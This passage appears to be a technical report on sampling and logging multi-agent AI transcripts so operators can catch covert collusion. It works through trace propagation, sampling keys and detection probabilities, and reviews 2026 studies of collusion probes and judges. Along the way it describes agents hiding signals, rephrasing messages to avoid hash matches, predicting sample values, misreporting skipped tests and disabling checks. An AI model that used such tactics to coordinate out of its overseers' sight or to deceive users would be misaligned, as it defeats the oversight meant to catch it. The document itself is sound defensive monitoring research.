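In the payment example, A is an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits up a job and starts subagents to do the parts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span type for this call, `invoke_agent`, with fields for the agent's name, the agent's identifier and the conversation. The conventions are still marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep producing the older format by default, so an operator may find both formats in one system.

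These conventions cover what each side records, but a protocol must also carry the trace identifier to B. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another across organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

The MCP version of July 28, 2026 reserves three names for trace context in `_meta`, the metadata field of each request. They are `traceparent`, `tracestate`, and `baggage`, which can hold any labels a developer chooses. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the standard W3C formats if the fields are present, but doesn't require anyone to send them. Some libraries already sent them before this version, but traces would break if one library wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix to it, according to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal for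 the change. With the names fixed, a trace can follow a tool call from A's application through the MCP server to anything the server calls, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If that tool starts B, B can join A's trace.

Whether this happens automatically depends on the library. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* reports that version 2 of MCP's Python package passes on trace context by itself. With version 1, Strands has to modify the package's private code to join the two sides when the server runs in the same process. The TypeScript library guarantees only that the fields get through, according to *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, so the application has to fill them in.

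A2A's guidance for businesses recommends that agents take part in distributed tracing and send the usual web headers. AG2, a framework for building agents, follows this recommendation, and its *Tracing Remote Agents* explains that the spans on both sides of an A2A call share one trace identifier. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that lets an agent return a list of its steps, such as tool calls, which the caller can nest inside its own list. When A calls B, A's record would then include B's account of what it did, even if the operator had lost B's transcript.

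An operator who runs both agents can usually get the same trace identifier into both records. They should check that it arrives, because neither protocol requires A to send it.

### When separate tasks meet in a shared file

Suppose instead that A and B work for different users on the same code repository. A writes in a notes file that the network check is unreliable and that others should switch it off. An hour later, B reads the note and switches off the check. Each user's request opened its own trace. Even if both agents reach the file through the same MCP server and send their trace context correctly, the server records one span in A's trace and another in B's. Sampling by trace therefore keeps both sides with probability *p*², the same as sampling each side independently.

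For a scheme spread over *t* traces, the operator keeps every trace with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The exponent is the number of traces, however many agents each one contains. Take twelve agents at a 10 percent sampling rate:

| How the twelve agents are spread | Chance of keeping all their logs |
| --- | --- |
| One trace | One in 10 |
| Four traces | One in 10,000 |
| Twelve traces | One in a trillion |

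This applies to head-based sampling, consistent sampling and a tail sampler's random rules, because each new trace gets its own random identifier.

The other identifiers in the protocol are too narrow to help. MCP used to give each client a session identifier when it connected to a server, but A and B would have had different ones, and the July 2026 version removed them. A request number only has to be unique among one sender's unanswered requests, so A and B can both send request number 2 at the same time.

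The explicit handles that replace sessions are more useful. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The model can also pass the handle to another agent. If agent A creates a basket and agent B adds something to it, both transcripts contain the same `basket_id`, so the operator can sample by that ID. This assumes that the operator records tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

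### Four alternative keys

A handle is one example of a key based on a shared resource. An operator could also use a conversation, the text of a message or an account:

| Key | Who can compute it | What it keeps together | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation or task identifier | The software that manages the conversation | All turns between two agents, even in different traces | Longer chains, and agents that never address each other |
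| Hash of the message text | Anyone who has the text | The writer and every reader of an identical copy | Edited or summarised text, and stock phrases |
| Name of the shared resource, perhaps with a time window | The software that runs the tool, or the server that holds the resource | Everyone who wrote to it or read it in that window | Copies, second names and very busy resources |
| Account or deployment | The operator, from login or billing data | Everything the account's agents did, through any channel | Parties in different accounts, and very large accounts |

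A conversation identifier solves the earlier problem of sampling that kept an agent's two o'clock exchange but dropped its three o'clock one. But under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software should record the identifier only when it is "readily available", for example when a framework manages the conversation history. Otherwise, the developer can add it.

A2A has a `contextId` for the conversation and a `taskId` for one piece of work within it. In LangChain's A2A server, each new turn starts a new task in the same context, so sampling by `taskId` would split a conversation that sampling by `contextId` would keep whole. In some systems, though, even a `contextId` covers only two parties. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker, an agent that passes work to other agents, creates its own identifiers for the requests it receives.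 If A asks one broker for help and that broker asks another, the job has two contexts, and an operator who samples each context with probability *p* captures both with probability *p*².

An operator can get around this by giving each job its own number and sending that number with every message. AWS recommends such a "correlation ID" for queues because it still connects the two sides if the receiver starts a new trace. This works in a queue because each message has a place for labels. A note in a text file usually has no such place, and A and B were never on the same job, so their numbers would differ.

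The shared identifier can be a hash of the message text, which needs no header and no cooperation between protocols. If two companies agreed on a hash function and a sampling rate, each could sample its own agent's transcript and both would keep the same exchanges. But even the backslash that Claude Code adds to some reports would break the match, and text in a shared file can change much more than that. Hashing each paragraph separately would preserve matches only for unedited paragraphs. A summary or translation would not match at all, and an agent could also deliberately avoid a match just by rephrasing the message.

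The shared identifier can be the name of a resource that both instances use, such as a file or web page. B only has to open the file A wrote to, not receive the same text. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for this name, `mcp.resource.uri`, and its *MCP* gives a database address and a file path as examples. The software should reduce each name to a standard form before hashing it, because one file can have several paths and one web page several addresses. It also has to find the name. If B reads the file with a shell command, the path is inside the command and may be relative to a folder that B opened ten steps earlier. A copy of the file under a new name gets a new key.

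Adding the date to the name stops a busy file from joining everyone who ever opened it, but it can also separate a pair. If A writes and B reads an hour later, midnight falls between them in 1 case out of 24, assuming they work around the clock. A week-long window reduces that to 1 in 168. If the gap is longer than the window, the pair always has two keys. The operator can instead use overlapping windows, such as two-day windows that start every day, and keep a transcript if either of its windows is in the sample. Any two visits less than a day apart then share a window, but the operator stores nearly twice as many transcripts.

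**Accounts and deployments.** An account or deployment ID is the only one of the four identifiers that doesn't require the operator to know how the agents communicated. If A and B have the same account, the operator keeps both their logs or neither, even if they used a channel that nobody thought to monitor. It can't link two purchasing agents at different companies.

The account has to come from a source the agents can't alter. MCP requests can include the client's name and version, but the client reports these itself, and the specification warns against relying on them for security. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agent traffic on Kubernetes, proposes using `baggage` to send the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agents. That helps when A's request passes through several services before it reaches B, provided the operator trusts all of them. The value also has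 to be available in time for sampling. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that software should supply by then when it creates an agent, and the list includes the model and the server but not the agent's identifier.

### One transcript with many keys

Each transcript belongs to one trace and one account, but it can contain hundreds of messages and mention dozens of files. The simplest rule is to keep a transcript if any of its keys is in the sample. This keeps both sides of an interaction together, but the operator keeps a far larger share of transcripts than the nominal sampling rate. If every agent opens 30 files and the operator samples file names at 1 percent, it keeps 26 percent of all transcripts.

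To get back to 1 percent of transcripts, the operator must lower the rate for file names to about 0.034 percent. Both transcripts from a pair that shares only one file are then kept about 0.043 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for separate draws and 1 percent for a shared trace. With message hashes and 200 different messages in each transcript, a pair that exchanged only one of them is kept about 0.015 percent of the time. That rises to 1 percent if A and B exchanged all 200.

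These keys are therefore more likely to capture both agents in a pair when the two share most of their activity. The operator can improve the chances for other pairs by excluding files that nearly every agent opens, such as a project's instructions, or by limiting the keys to places where agents can write.

### One random value for several traces

OpenTelemetry provides a way to sample a group of traces together. Normally, software takes the random value *R* from the trace identifier, but the `rv` key can replace it. OpenTelemetry lists giving independent traces the same `rv` as one of its uses. For the shared repository, it would work like this:

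1. The software that launches agents hashes the repository's name and keeps 14 hexadecimal digits.
2. It starts A's trace and B's trace with different trace identifiers, but writes these digits as `rv` in both.
3. Every component passes on `rv` unchanged and compares it with its own threshold.

The chance of capturing both traces is now the lower of the two sampling rates, as if A and B had worked on one request. For the twelve agents in four traces, the chance of capturing all four traces rises from one in 10,000 back to one in 10. The traces remain separate, so a slow request in one doesn't clutter the other, and the threshold rule doesn't change. An operator who already samples by a hash of something else, such as an account number, can convert that decision into an `rv` value.

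The launcher needs the group's identifier before the trace begins, because OpenTelemetry advises against changing `rv` once it belongs to a trace. The group can therefore be a repository, an account or a batch of jobs, but not a file that A happens to open after 20 minutes. For such files, the software that stores transcripts can make the sampling decision when the run ends, using the list of files the agent opened.

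If agents could read `rv`, they could predict the sample, and two agents that compared values could find out that they were in the same group. An operator looking for forbidden coordination should keep the values in a table that only the logging software can read, although standard OpenTelemetry samplers would need changes to use it.

A span link connects traces after they have started. It contains the other span's trace and span identifiers, flags, and `tracestate`. If the notes file stored this information with each note, B's software could link its reading of the note to A's writing of it. A reviewer who had B's trace could then look up A's. A's trace would have no link to B's, since B had not read the note when A wrote it.

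Links can influence sampling only if they exist when the sampler decides. This works when B takes a job from a queue, because B's software can identify the job's sender before B starts. Suppose the software keeps B's trace if its own draw succeeds or the linked trace was sampled. The operator captures both sides with probability *p* instead of *p*², and keeps B's trace with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², nearly twice as often when *p* is small. But if B's job combines work from 100 other traces and *p* is 1 percent, the software keeps B's trace 64 percent of the time.

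### When a key covers too many instances

A shared key keeps all of a group or none of it. This hardly matters for a pair, but an account can have thousands of agents, and over a thousand used one message board in July 2026. If the operator samples groups with probability *p*, and group *i* has *s*<sub>*i*</sub> transcripts, the variance of the number of transcripts kept is

*p*(1 − *p*) Σ*s*<sub>*i*</sub>².

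The squares mean that a few large groups can account for most of the variation. The operator with 50,000 runs a day and a 1 percent rate keeps 500 transcripts on an average day, whatever the key. If all groups are the same size, the days look like this:

| Transcripts per group | Groups per day | Standard deviation of the daily number kept | Chance of keeping nothing that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
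| 1 | 50,000 | 22 | Almost zero |
| 10 | 5,000 | 70 | Almost zero |
| 100 | 500 | 222 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 704 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2,225 | 95% |

With groups of 1,000, the operator gets no transcripts on three days out of five and 1,000 or more on each of the others. They take up 1.6 gigabytes, so storing them is easy, but reviewers with time for 500 transcripts a day would have no work on most days and too much on the rest.

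If the key is only an account's name, its hash never changes, so most accounts never enter the sample. With 50 accounts and a 1 percent sampling rate, the operator will probably never see a transcript from any of them. Adding the date to the name gives each account a new draw every day, which raises its chance of entering the sample at least once to 26 percent over 30 days and 97 percent over a year. This is still slow for catching a scheme that lasts a week.

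A compromise is to sample more groups and keep only part of each. The operator selects groups with probability *P* and then keeps each transcript in a selected group with probability *q*, by a separate draw. The overall sampling rate is *Pq*, and the chance of having both sides of a pair is *Pq*². For an overall rate of 1 percent and groups of 1,000:

| Groups selected | Transcripts kept in each | Both sides of a given pair | Standard deviation of the daily number kept | Chance of keeping nothing that day |
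| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 704 | 61% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 213 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 22 | Almost zero |

The middle row seems a reasonable choice for large groups. The operator sees an average of five accounts a day instead of one every two days, with about 100 transcripts from each, which form 4,950 possible pairs. The same split would be a poor choice for groups of two, because it would lose 90 percent of the pairs that whole-group sampling would keep. The number of transcripts needed to reveal a scheme depends on what each one shows by itself, so no single split suits every purpose.

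### A short entry for every exchange

An operator who chooses one key in advance has to guess how the agents will interact. Logging at two levels reduces the guesswork. The software writes a short entry for every exchange, recording the instance, the time, the resource and whether the instance read or wrote to it. It keeps full transcripts only for a sample selected by the key. In the shared repository, the entries would show that A wrote to the notes file at two o'clock and B read it at three, regardless of which transcripts the operator had kept.

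An entry with these fields plus a trace identifier and an account number takes about 200 bytes. Even if all 200 calls in every run touched something shared, 50,000 runs a day would produce 10 million entries, or 2 gigabytes. Full transcripts of the same runs take 80 gigabytes, and a 1 percent sample takes 0.8. The entries would take up more space than the sampled transcripts, but the two together would take up only 3.5 percent as much as full transcripts.

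Because the list of exchanges is complete, the operator can count contacts directly instead of estimating them from a sample. The list also shows which items nobody read, whereas Ertl's estimator could not distinguish an unread item from one whose reader's transcript was missing. If the operator has B's transcript but not A's, the list entry still shows that A existed and which account it ran under.

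The entries are most useful if the operator holds all transcripts for a short time, such as a week, before deleting most of them. That takes 560 gigabytes in this example. The operator can then choose the sample from the list after the agents have met, and fetch both sides of each sampled exchange. This also solves the problem of group size, because the list shows how many agents used each resource before anyone fetches a transcript. For a note with one writer and 1,000 readers, the operator could keep the writer's transcript and those of 20 randomly chosen readers, and count each of those readers as 50. If a judge flags B's transcript during the holding period, the operator can use the list to find and save the transcripts of the agents B interacted with.

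The entries should come from the server or gateway that handles the resource, since an agent could alter its own. MCP's July 2026 version requires HTTP headers that name the method and the tool, so a gateway can log both without reading the request body. But when an agent calls a search tool, the header gives only the tool's name, and the search query is in the body. If a client sends no trace context, the operator has to match entries by account and time.

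On the public web, the operator doesn't control the server and has to rely on its own outgoing connections. If the traffic is encrypted, its equipment may record which site an agent visited but not which page. There can also be too many entries to be useful. The two purchasing agents that match each other's prices would both appear as readers of a price page, along with thousands of ordinary customers' agents. AWS suggests searching traces for unusual patterns, such as agents that call unexpected services. The same kind of search would work on the entries but would probably miss these two agents.

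## How joint records change the chance of catching coordination

A shared key lets an operator keep both sides of an exchange, but the second side takes up storage that could have held one side of another exchange. The choice between consistent and independent sampling therefore depends on how much more a reviewer can learn from two sides than from one.

### The break-even point

Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a reviewer recognises coordination when shown one side of a coordinating exchange, and *d*<sub>2</sub> the probability when shown both sides. For now, we assume that the two transcripts are equally long and equally revealing, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm.

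Under independent sampling, the operator has both sides with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance of catching a given exchange is therefore

*p*²*d*<sub>2</sub> + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*<sub>1</sub>.

Under consistent sampling at equal rates, the operator has both sides or neither, and the chance is

*p* *d*<sub>2</sub>.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

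*p*(1 − *p*)(*d*<sub>2</sub> − 2*d*<sub>1</sub>).

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive at every sampling rate between 0 and 100 percent, so the last bracket alone determines which method catches more coordination. Joint records catch more exactly when seeing both sides of an exchange is more than twice as likely to reveal coordination as seeing one, whether the operator keeps 1 percent of transcripts or half of them. The 2 reflects the wider coverage of independent sampling, which at low rates reaches almost twice as many exchanges for the same storage.

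Suppose that each log has a 1 percent chance of being sampled (*p*), and that the chance of detecting coordination is 5 percent from one side of an exchange (*d*<sub>1</sub>) and 60 percent from both (*d*<sub>2</sub>). Independent sampling then catches 0.105 percent of coordinating exchanges. Consistent sampling, which keeps both sides or neither, catches 0.6 percent, nearly six times as many.

Adding the second transcript may not double the chance of catching coordination. If a reviewer reads A's and B's transcripts without comparing them, and has an independent 5 percent chance of catching it in each, *d*<sub>2</sub> is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. That is slightly less than double, so the operator would do better with two transcripts from different exchanges. Joint records are worthwhile only if comparing the transcripts provides evidence that neither gives alone, as when A assures the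 user that all tests pass and B's transcript shows that three were skipped. If one transcript already reveals the coordination more than half the time, joint records can't be the better choice, because double that chance would exceed 100 percent.

In the payment example, B's transcript shows the skipped tests, while A's shows only a plausible report. If *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the chances of recognizing the problem from each transcript alone, the same subtraction gives the condition *d*<sub>2</sub> > *d*<sub>A</sub> + *d*<sub>B</sub>, even if the operator samples A and B at different rates. Suppose a reviewer spots the problem 50 percent of the time from B's transcript, 2 percent from A's and 55 percent from both. Consistent sampling is then slightly better than independent sampling. But an operator who drops A's transcripts and samples B's at 2 percent catches 1 percent of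 these cases, compared with 0.55 percent from sampling pairs at 1 percent, which keeps the same number of transcripts. If one kind of agent does nearly all of the incriminating work, it makes sense to keep more of that agent's logs before trying to capture pairs.

### Two hundred exchanges between the same agents

Agents that coordinate will often do so more than once. Suppose A and B have 200 coordinating exchanges, each with its own sampling key, perhaps because A starts B 200 times and each job opens a new trace. If the reviewer's success on each exchange is independent of the others, the operator catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>200</sup>, where *c* is the chance of catching a single exchange. That is about 19 percent with independent sampling and 70 percent with consistent sampling.

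If all 200 exchanges share one key, consistent sampling keeps all of them or none, so the chance of catching the coordination is at most 1 percent, however obvious it is. If the two whole transcripts are sampled independently, the operator has exactly one of them 1.98 percent of the time. A reviewer with a separate 5 percent chance of recognising the coordination in each of that transcript's 200 exchanges is almost certain to recognise it at least once, so the total chance of catching it is about 2 percent.

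Between these extremes, the 200 exchanges might fall into several pairs of transcripts, each pair with its own key:

| Exchanges in each pair of transcripts | Pairs of transcripts | Caught with independent sampling | Caught with consistent sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 19% | 70% |
| 5 | 40 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 15% | 18% |
| 20 | 10 | 12% | 10% |
| 50 | 4 | 7% | 4% |
| 200 | 1 | 2% | 1% |

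The expected number of stored exchange records is the same in every row. Both methods do worse as the exchanges bunch together, but consistent sampling loses more. With *m* exchanges in each pair of transcripts, the chance of recognition from one transcript is 1 − (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*m*</sup>, which passes 50 percent at the 14th exchange, so from then on the second transcript can't double it. This is another reason to add a date to a long-lived key such as an account name, since the date divides a long relationship into several draws.

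The top row overstates how well both methods work if the 200 exchanges come from one long run, because the operator would then be sampling isolated messages. In that case, *d*<sub>2</sub> would probably be far below 60 percent. The 70 percent figure fits 200 short jobs with small complete transcripts.

### When the reviewer's chances are not independent

A reviewer who misses a disguise in the first exchange will probably miss it in the fiftieth. In the extreme case, the disguise either works every time or never does. Suppose that a reviewer can recognise 5 percent of coordinating pairs from any one-sided record, another 55 percent only from a record of both sides, and the remaining 40 percent not at all.

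With one key for all 200 exchanges, independent sampling now catches the pair 0.1 percent of the time and consistent sampling 0.6 percent. A long transcript reveals no more than a single exchange, so independent sampling loses its advantage. With 200 separate keys, independent sampling catches the pair about 6 percent of the time and consistent sampling about 52 percent. The reversal at 14 exchanges therefore depends on the agents making new, unrelated slips. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, and an operator who doesn't know where can't choose between the methods by counting exchanges.

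Some coordination also can't be recognised from a single exchange, even when both sides are recorded. For example, two purchasing agents might each choose a high or a low price every round, half the time each. They would match in about half of the rounds if they chose independently, and in every round if they coordinated. Either agent's log alone looks the same in both cases, so collecting more one-sided records doesn't help. Paired records do help, because the evidence builds up over rounds, and independent agents would match in seven out of seven rounds only once in 128 tries.

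If the round number is the sampling key, consistent sampling at 1 percent collects seven pairs from about 700 rounds, while independent sampling at the same rate needs about 70,000. With real prices, two copies of the same model that see the same market may often choose the same price without coordinating, so the operator would need to know how often honest pairs match.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes tests of this kind for agents from different organisations. One test measures how strongly an agent's outputs predict the outcome across repeated runs. Another shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones. The motivating example is a procurement platform where supplier agents secretly agree who wins each round, though each bid looks defensible by itself.

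Ghanem also argues from information theory that if agents pass few enough hidden bits per round, a monitor that sees only their behaviour can do no better than chance. In that case, neither *d*<sub>1</sub> nor *d*<sub>2</sub> is better than chance, and a better sampling method won't help. The paper's detection results are placeholders until the experiments are complete, so they can't be used to estimate either probability.

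### Larger groups

For *k* agents and a low sampling rate, independent sampling nearly always yields one log if it yields any, so the chance of catching the group is about *kp* *d*<sub>1</sub>. Consistent sampling keeps all *k* logs with probability *p* and catches the group with probability *p* *d*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *d*<sub>*k*</sub> is the chance of recognition from the complete set. Joint records therefore win roughly when

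*d*<sub>*k*</sub> > *k* *d*<sub>1</sub>.

If *d*<sub>1</sub> is 5 percent, the complete set of logs for five agents has to have more than a 25 percent chance of revealing coordination, which seems plausible. For 20 agents, the chance would have to be more than 100 percent, which is impossible.

This is an approximation, because with three or more agents the operator may also hold some of the logs but not all. For three agents the exact condition is

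(1 + *p*)*d*<sub>3</sub> > 3(1 − *p*)*d*<sub>1</sub> + 3*p* *d*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose three instances coordinate, and the chance of detecting it is 5 percent from one log, 60 percent from two and 62 percent from all three. At a 1 percent sampling rate, joint records catch the coordination far more often than independently sampled logs. At 50 percent, they catch it slightly less often (31 percent of the time, against 32), because independent sampling often captures two of the logs and the third adds little. The rule that the sampling rate doesn't affect which method catches more therefore holds only for two parties.

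In a group of 1,000 agents, a 1 percent independent sample contains about ten logs. If each log has a separate 5 percent chance of exposing the group, the operator catches it 39 percent of the time, compared with at most 1 percent when one key covers the whole group. Those ten logs also form 45 pairs that a reviewer can compare. The compromise from the previous section, which selects 10 percent of groups and then 10 percent of the transcripts in each, would catch the group about 10 percent of the time, but the reviewer would then have about 100 transcripts.

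So for large groups, the choice depends mainly on whether *d*<sub>1</sub> is a few percent or close to zero. The transcripts from July 2026 can help show which it is in one real case.

### Signals combined across agents

Several studies from 2026 try to detect *collusion*, this literature's usual word for coordination that harms others or that the operator did not approve. They give the monitor a signal from every agent, so they don't measure how sampling affects detection. Ghanem formally allows for a monitor that sees only some agents, and reports that earlier detectors left this condition untested or covered it only in part. No study has published *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> for the same set of exchanges, but the existing results give some idea of when recording the second side should help.

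In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios, each run with and without collusion. Four agents discussed a choice and voted, and in the collusion runs two of them had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote. The researchers scored each agent with a probe and tried five ways of combining the agents' signals into one verdict on the group. The simplest took the highest score. Others compared the two highest scores with the two lowest, or measured how similar the agents' internal states were.

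They then tested these methods on new tasks, including a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and hides the count in its table talk, and a partner uses it to size bets. This is close to the ideal case for joint records, because the remarks mean little without the bets. On each of four models, the best method separated colluding from honest games almost perfectly, but which method was best varied with the model and the task. No way of combining the agents' signals consistently did better than looking only at the most suspicious agent.

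Having both sides of the visible conversation did not make the signal easy to spot. LLM judges given the blackjack transcripts could not tell colluding games from the others unless they also had examples of the signalling. With examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught all of the colluding blackjack games but only 38 percent of the collusion in a more varied set of tasks, such as code review and news framing. The blackjack test had only 20 honest games, so the 1 percent figure is rough. Even if none of the 20 raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

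Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to judge each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded, which in this test meant accepting work it could not verify. The researchers measured each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random colluding round above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The highest single score reached 0.49. The method that compared the agents' internal states reached 0.64, and a classifier given both agents' full states reached 0.73.

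Of all the results, this one comes closest to showing that records of both sides can be more than twice as informative as records of one. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, which the paper doesn't report, an AUROC of 0.73 would mean catching about 7 percent of collusion at a 1 percent false alarm rate, while 0.49 would mean catching about 1 percent. This interpretation has two problems. The single-score method also needs both agents' records, because it picks the more suspicious of the two, and the researchers say they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement.

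### What the monitors were detecting

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, raise the more basic objection that a probe could score well in earlier tests by detecting the instruction to collude, since every colluder had one and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe recipe from Rose and colleagues could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

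Their committees had three to eight members, of whom one or more colluded. The members talked in public for four rounds and then voted. Some earlier tests had scored an episode after the vote, when simply checking for votes in favour of the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.99. Mohsin and Rahman scored every attempt before the vote, whether or not it later succeeded. They used 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 other episodes, and set each monitor to raise false alarms on 1 percent of the latter:

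| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stance reader | Which option each member argues for in public, in every round | 5% |
| Two LLM judges | The public conversation | 10% and 25% |
| Decision probe | Internal states, after training on agents that chose freely whether to join | 45% |
| Word-count classifier | Each agent's instructions and private messages | 49% |
| Instruction-level probe | Internal states, after training that included refusers | 86% |

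The stance reader did badly because it caught none of the 57 percent of attempts in which no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. On a second task, a code review, it caught 36 percent of all attempts.

The best probe's 86 percent is also less impressive than it looks. When the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text that the model processed, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe responded to agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt, so it detects more than the wording of an instruction. But it also flagged 59 percent of the agents that had the instruction and never acted on it.

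Looking at the whole group did little to improve detection in these tests. Using the highest score from any single agent caught 86 percent of attempts, while two methods that searched for the most suspicious subgroup caught 85 and 76 percent. The subgroup search was useful for identifying the members. One version identified exactly the right agents without being given their number, although with this probe that mostly meant finding the agents that had received the instruction.

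### What one full transcript would have contained

The monitors in these experiments saw less than an operator with full transcripts would. Every committee member reads all earlier public messages, so any member's transcript would contain nearly the whole public discussion. A colluder's transcript would also contain its instructions and the private messages from its partners. Given only the instructions and private messages, the word-count classifier in the table caught about half of the attempts, and a competent reader would presumably do better.

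For collusion of this kind, one colluder's transcript already holds most of the evidence and the partner's repeats much of it, so *d*<sub>2</sub> is unlikely to be twice *d*<sub>1</sub>. Independent sampling is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects agents to discuss their plans in writing, because it covers more conversations for the same storage. The case for joint records is stronger when the agents don't state the plan, or when one agent's words make sense only alongside the other's actions, as in the blackjack game.

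The evidence on how often agents state their plans is mixed. Rose and colleagues had an LLM judge read the agents' justifications and later reflections, and it found that the agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds mentioned above. Mohsin and Rahman looked at episodes from the research group that had designed that test. The agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel, so a simple word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the researchers' own probe did no better than chance. The two teams used different episodes and read different parts of the record, so their results don't contradict each other. The results suggest that an operator who keeps an agent's stated reasons but drops its messages could make *d*<sub>1</sub> much lower than necessary.

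### Honest groups that look like colluders

False alarms change the comparison in two opposite ways. First suppose that reviewers wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent records, one-sided or two-sided, and that 100 of every million exchanges are coordinated. With the earlier detection rates and a 1 percent sampling rate, the operator can expect from a million exchanges:

| | False alarms | Coordinating exchanges caught | False alarms for each one caught |
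| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sampling | 199 | 0.105 | About 1,900 |
| Consistent sampling | 100 | 0.6 | About 170 |

Independent sampling gives the reviewer nearly twice as many records, and so nearly twice as many chances to raise a false alarm. To equalize the number of false alarms, the operator would have to set a stricter threshold for one-sided records, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent, which lowers *d*<sub>1</sub>. A fair test of the doubling rule would therefore measure *d*<sub>2</sub> at one false-alarm rate and *d*<sub>1</sub> at half that rate.

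The second transcript can also clear an innocent agent, for example by showing a good reason for an odd instruction.

Two-sided records also make honest teamwork more visible, and honest teamwork can look a lot like collusion. Mohsin and Rahman included in their study agents with a private channel and a legitimate reason to use it, agents that openly preferred the target option, and groups openly pressured to choose it because of cost. They also rebuilt a published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose internal state differs from the norm. It flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 85 percent of refusers, 76 percent of honest coordinators and 19 percent of ordinary agents. At these rates, if 10,000 agents included 1,000 honest coordinators, 9,000 ordinary agents and no colluders, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,470 of them.

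The decision probe did better, but honest coordinators were still its worst source of false alarms. It seemed to detect private agreement more than hidden intent. A reviewer with two transcripts may make the same mistake, since the transcripts will show that the agents planned something together but may not show whether the operator would have approved.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion. The difference depends on context, and current detection methods have trouble identifying it. They warn that if operators penalise every form of coordination, agents may stop cooperating even when cooperation helps. A two-sided record is therefore most useful if the operator also records what the agents had permission to coordinate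 on.

False-alarm rates also change when the task changes. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1 percent false alarms on each of two tasks, then applied it unchanged to the other task. The actual rates were 2.5 percent and 4 percent. The monitor still ranked the episodes well, so resetting the threshold on honest traffic from the new task would fix most of the increase.

Such a drift would add a lot of review work for the operator with 50,000 runs a day. If 50 of those runs involve collusion and a judge reads every run, a 25 percent detection rate catches about 12 of them. The operator would also have to clear about 500 innocent runs each day at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and about 2,000 at 4 percent.

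### Reading one side first

Authorities that investigate human cartels usually combine broad and deep review. They run statistical screens over large numbers of bids and prices, then audit the flagged cases, as Idowu and colleagues describe. In procurement, the screens measure features such as how bids are distributed and whether bidders take turns winning. This requires a kind of joint record, because the data must include the competing bids on each contract.

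An operator who holds all transcripts for a week can do something similar by reading one transcript from each exchange and fetching the other only if the first looks suspicious. Suppose this screen flags a share *s* of coordinating exchanges and a share *f* of innocent ones. When coordination is rare, each exchange takes about 1 + *f* readings instead of two. If the second transcript then helps as much as it would in a random pair, screening catches more than reading random pairs whenever

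*s* > (1 + *f*)/2.

With *f* at 10 percent, the screen has to flag more than 55 percent of coordinating exchanges, which few of the monitors above could do at a tolerable false-alarm rate. But if a small model does the first reading at a twentieth of the cost, and a better reviewer then reads both transcripts of every flagged exchange, the required share falls to 12.5 percent. With *f* at 1 percent, it falls to 3.5 percent. By that measure, even the weaker of the two LLM judges would be good enough, if it did as well on one agent's transcript as on a committee's public discussion.

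The operator can also save the screen's score for every transcript, since four-byte scores for 10 million exchanges a day take up only 40 megabytes. It can then add up the scores across agents that used the same file, account or message board, including agents whose transcripts it later deletes. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that pooling suspicion across transcripts catches distributed misuse about 30 percent earlier than scoring each transcript alone, though the advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows.

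Pooling transcripts works only if the operator can tell which ones to combine. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked one instance at a time missed activity divided among several instances, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

Like a trigger, a screen does not help catch coordination that looks ordinary from each side. In that case *s* equals *f*, and reading random pairs always catches more of it for the same effort.

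## What the records of the July 2026 OpenAI agent message board show

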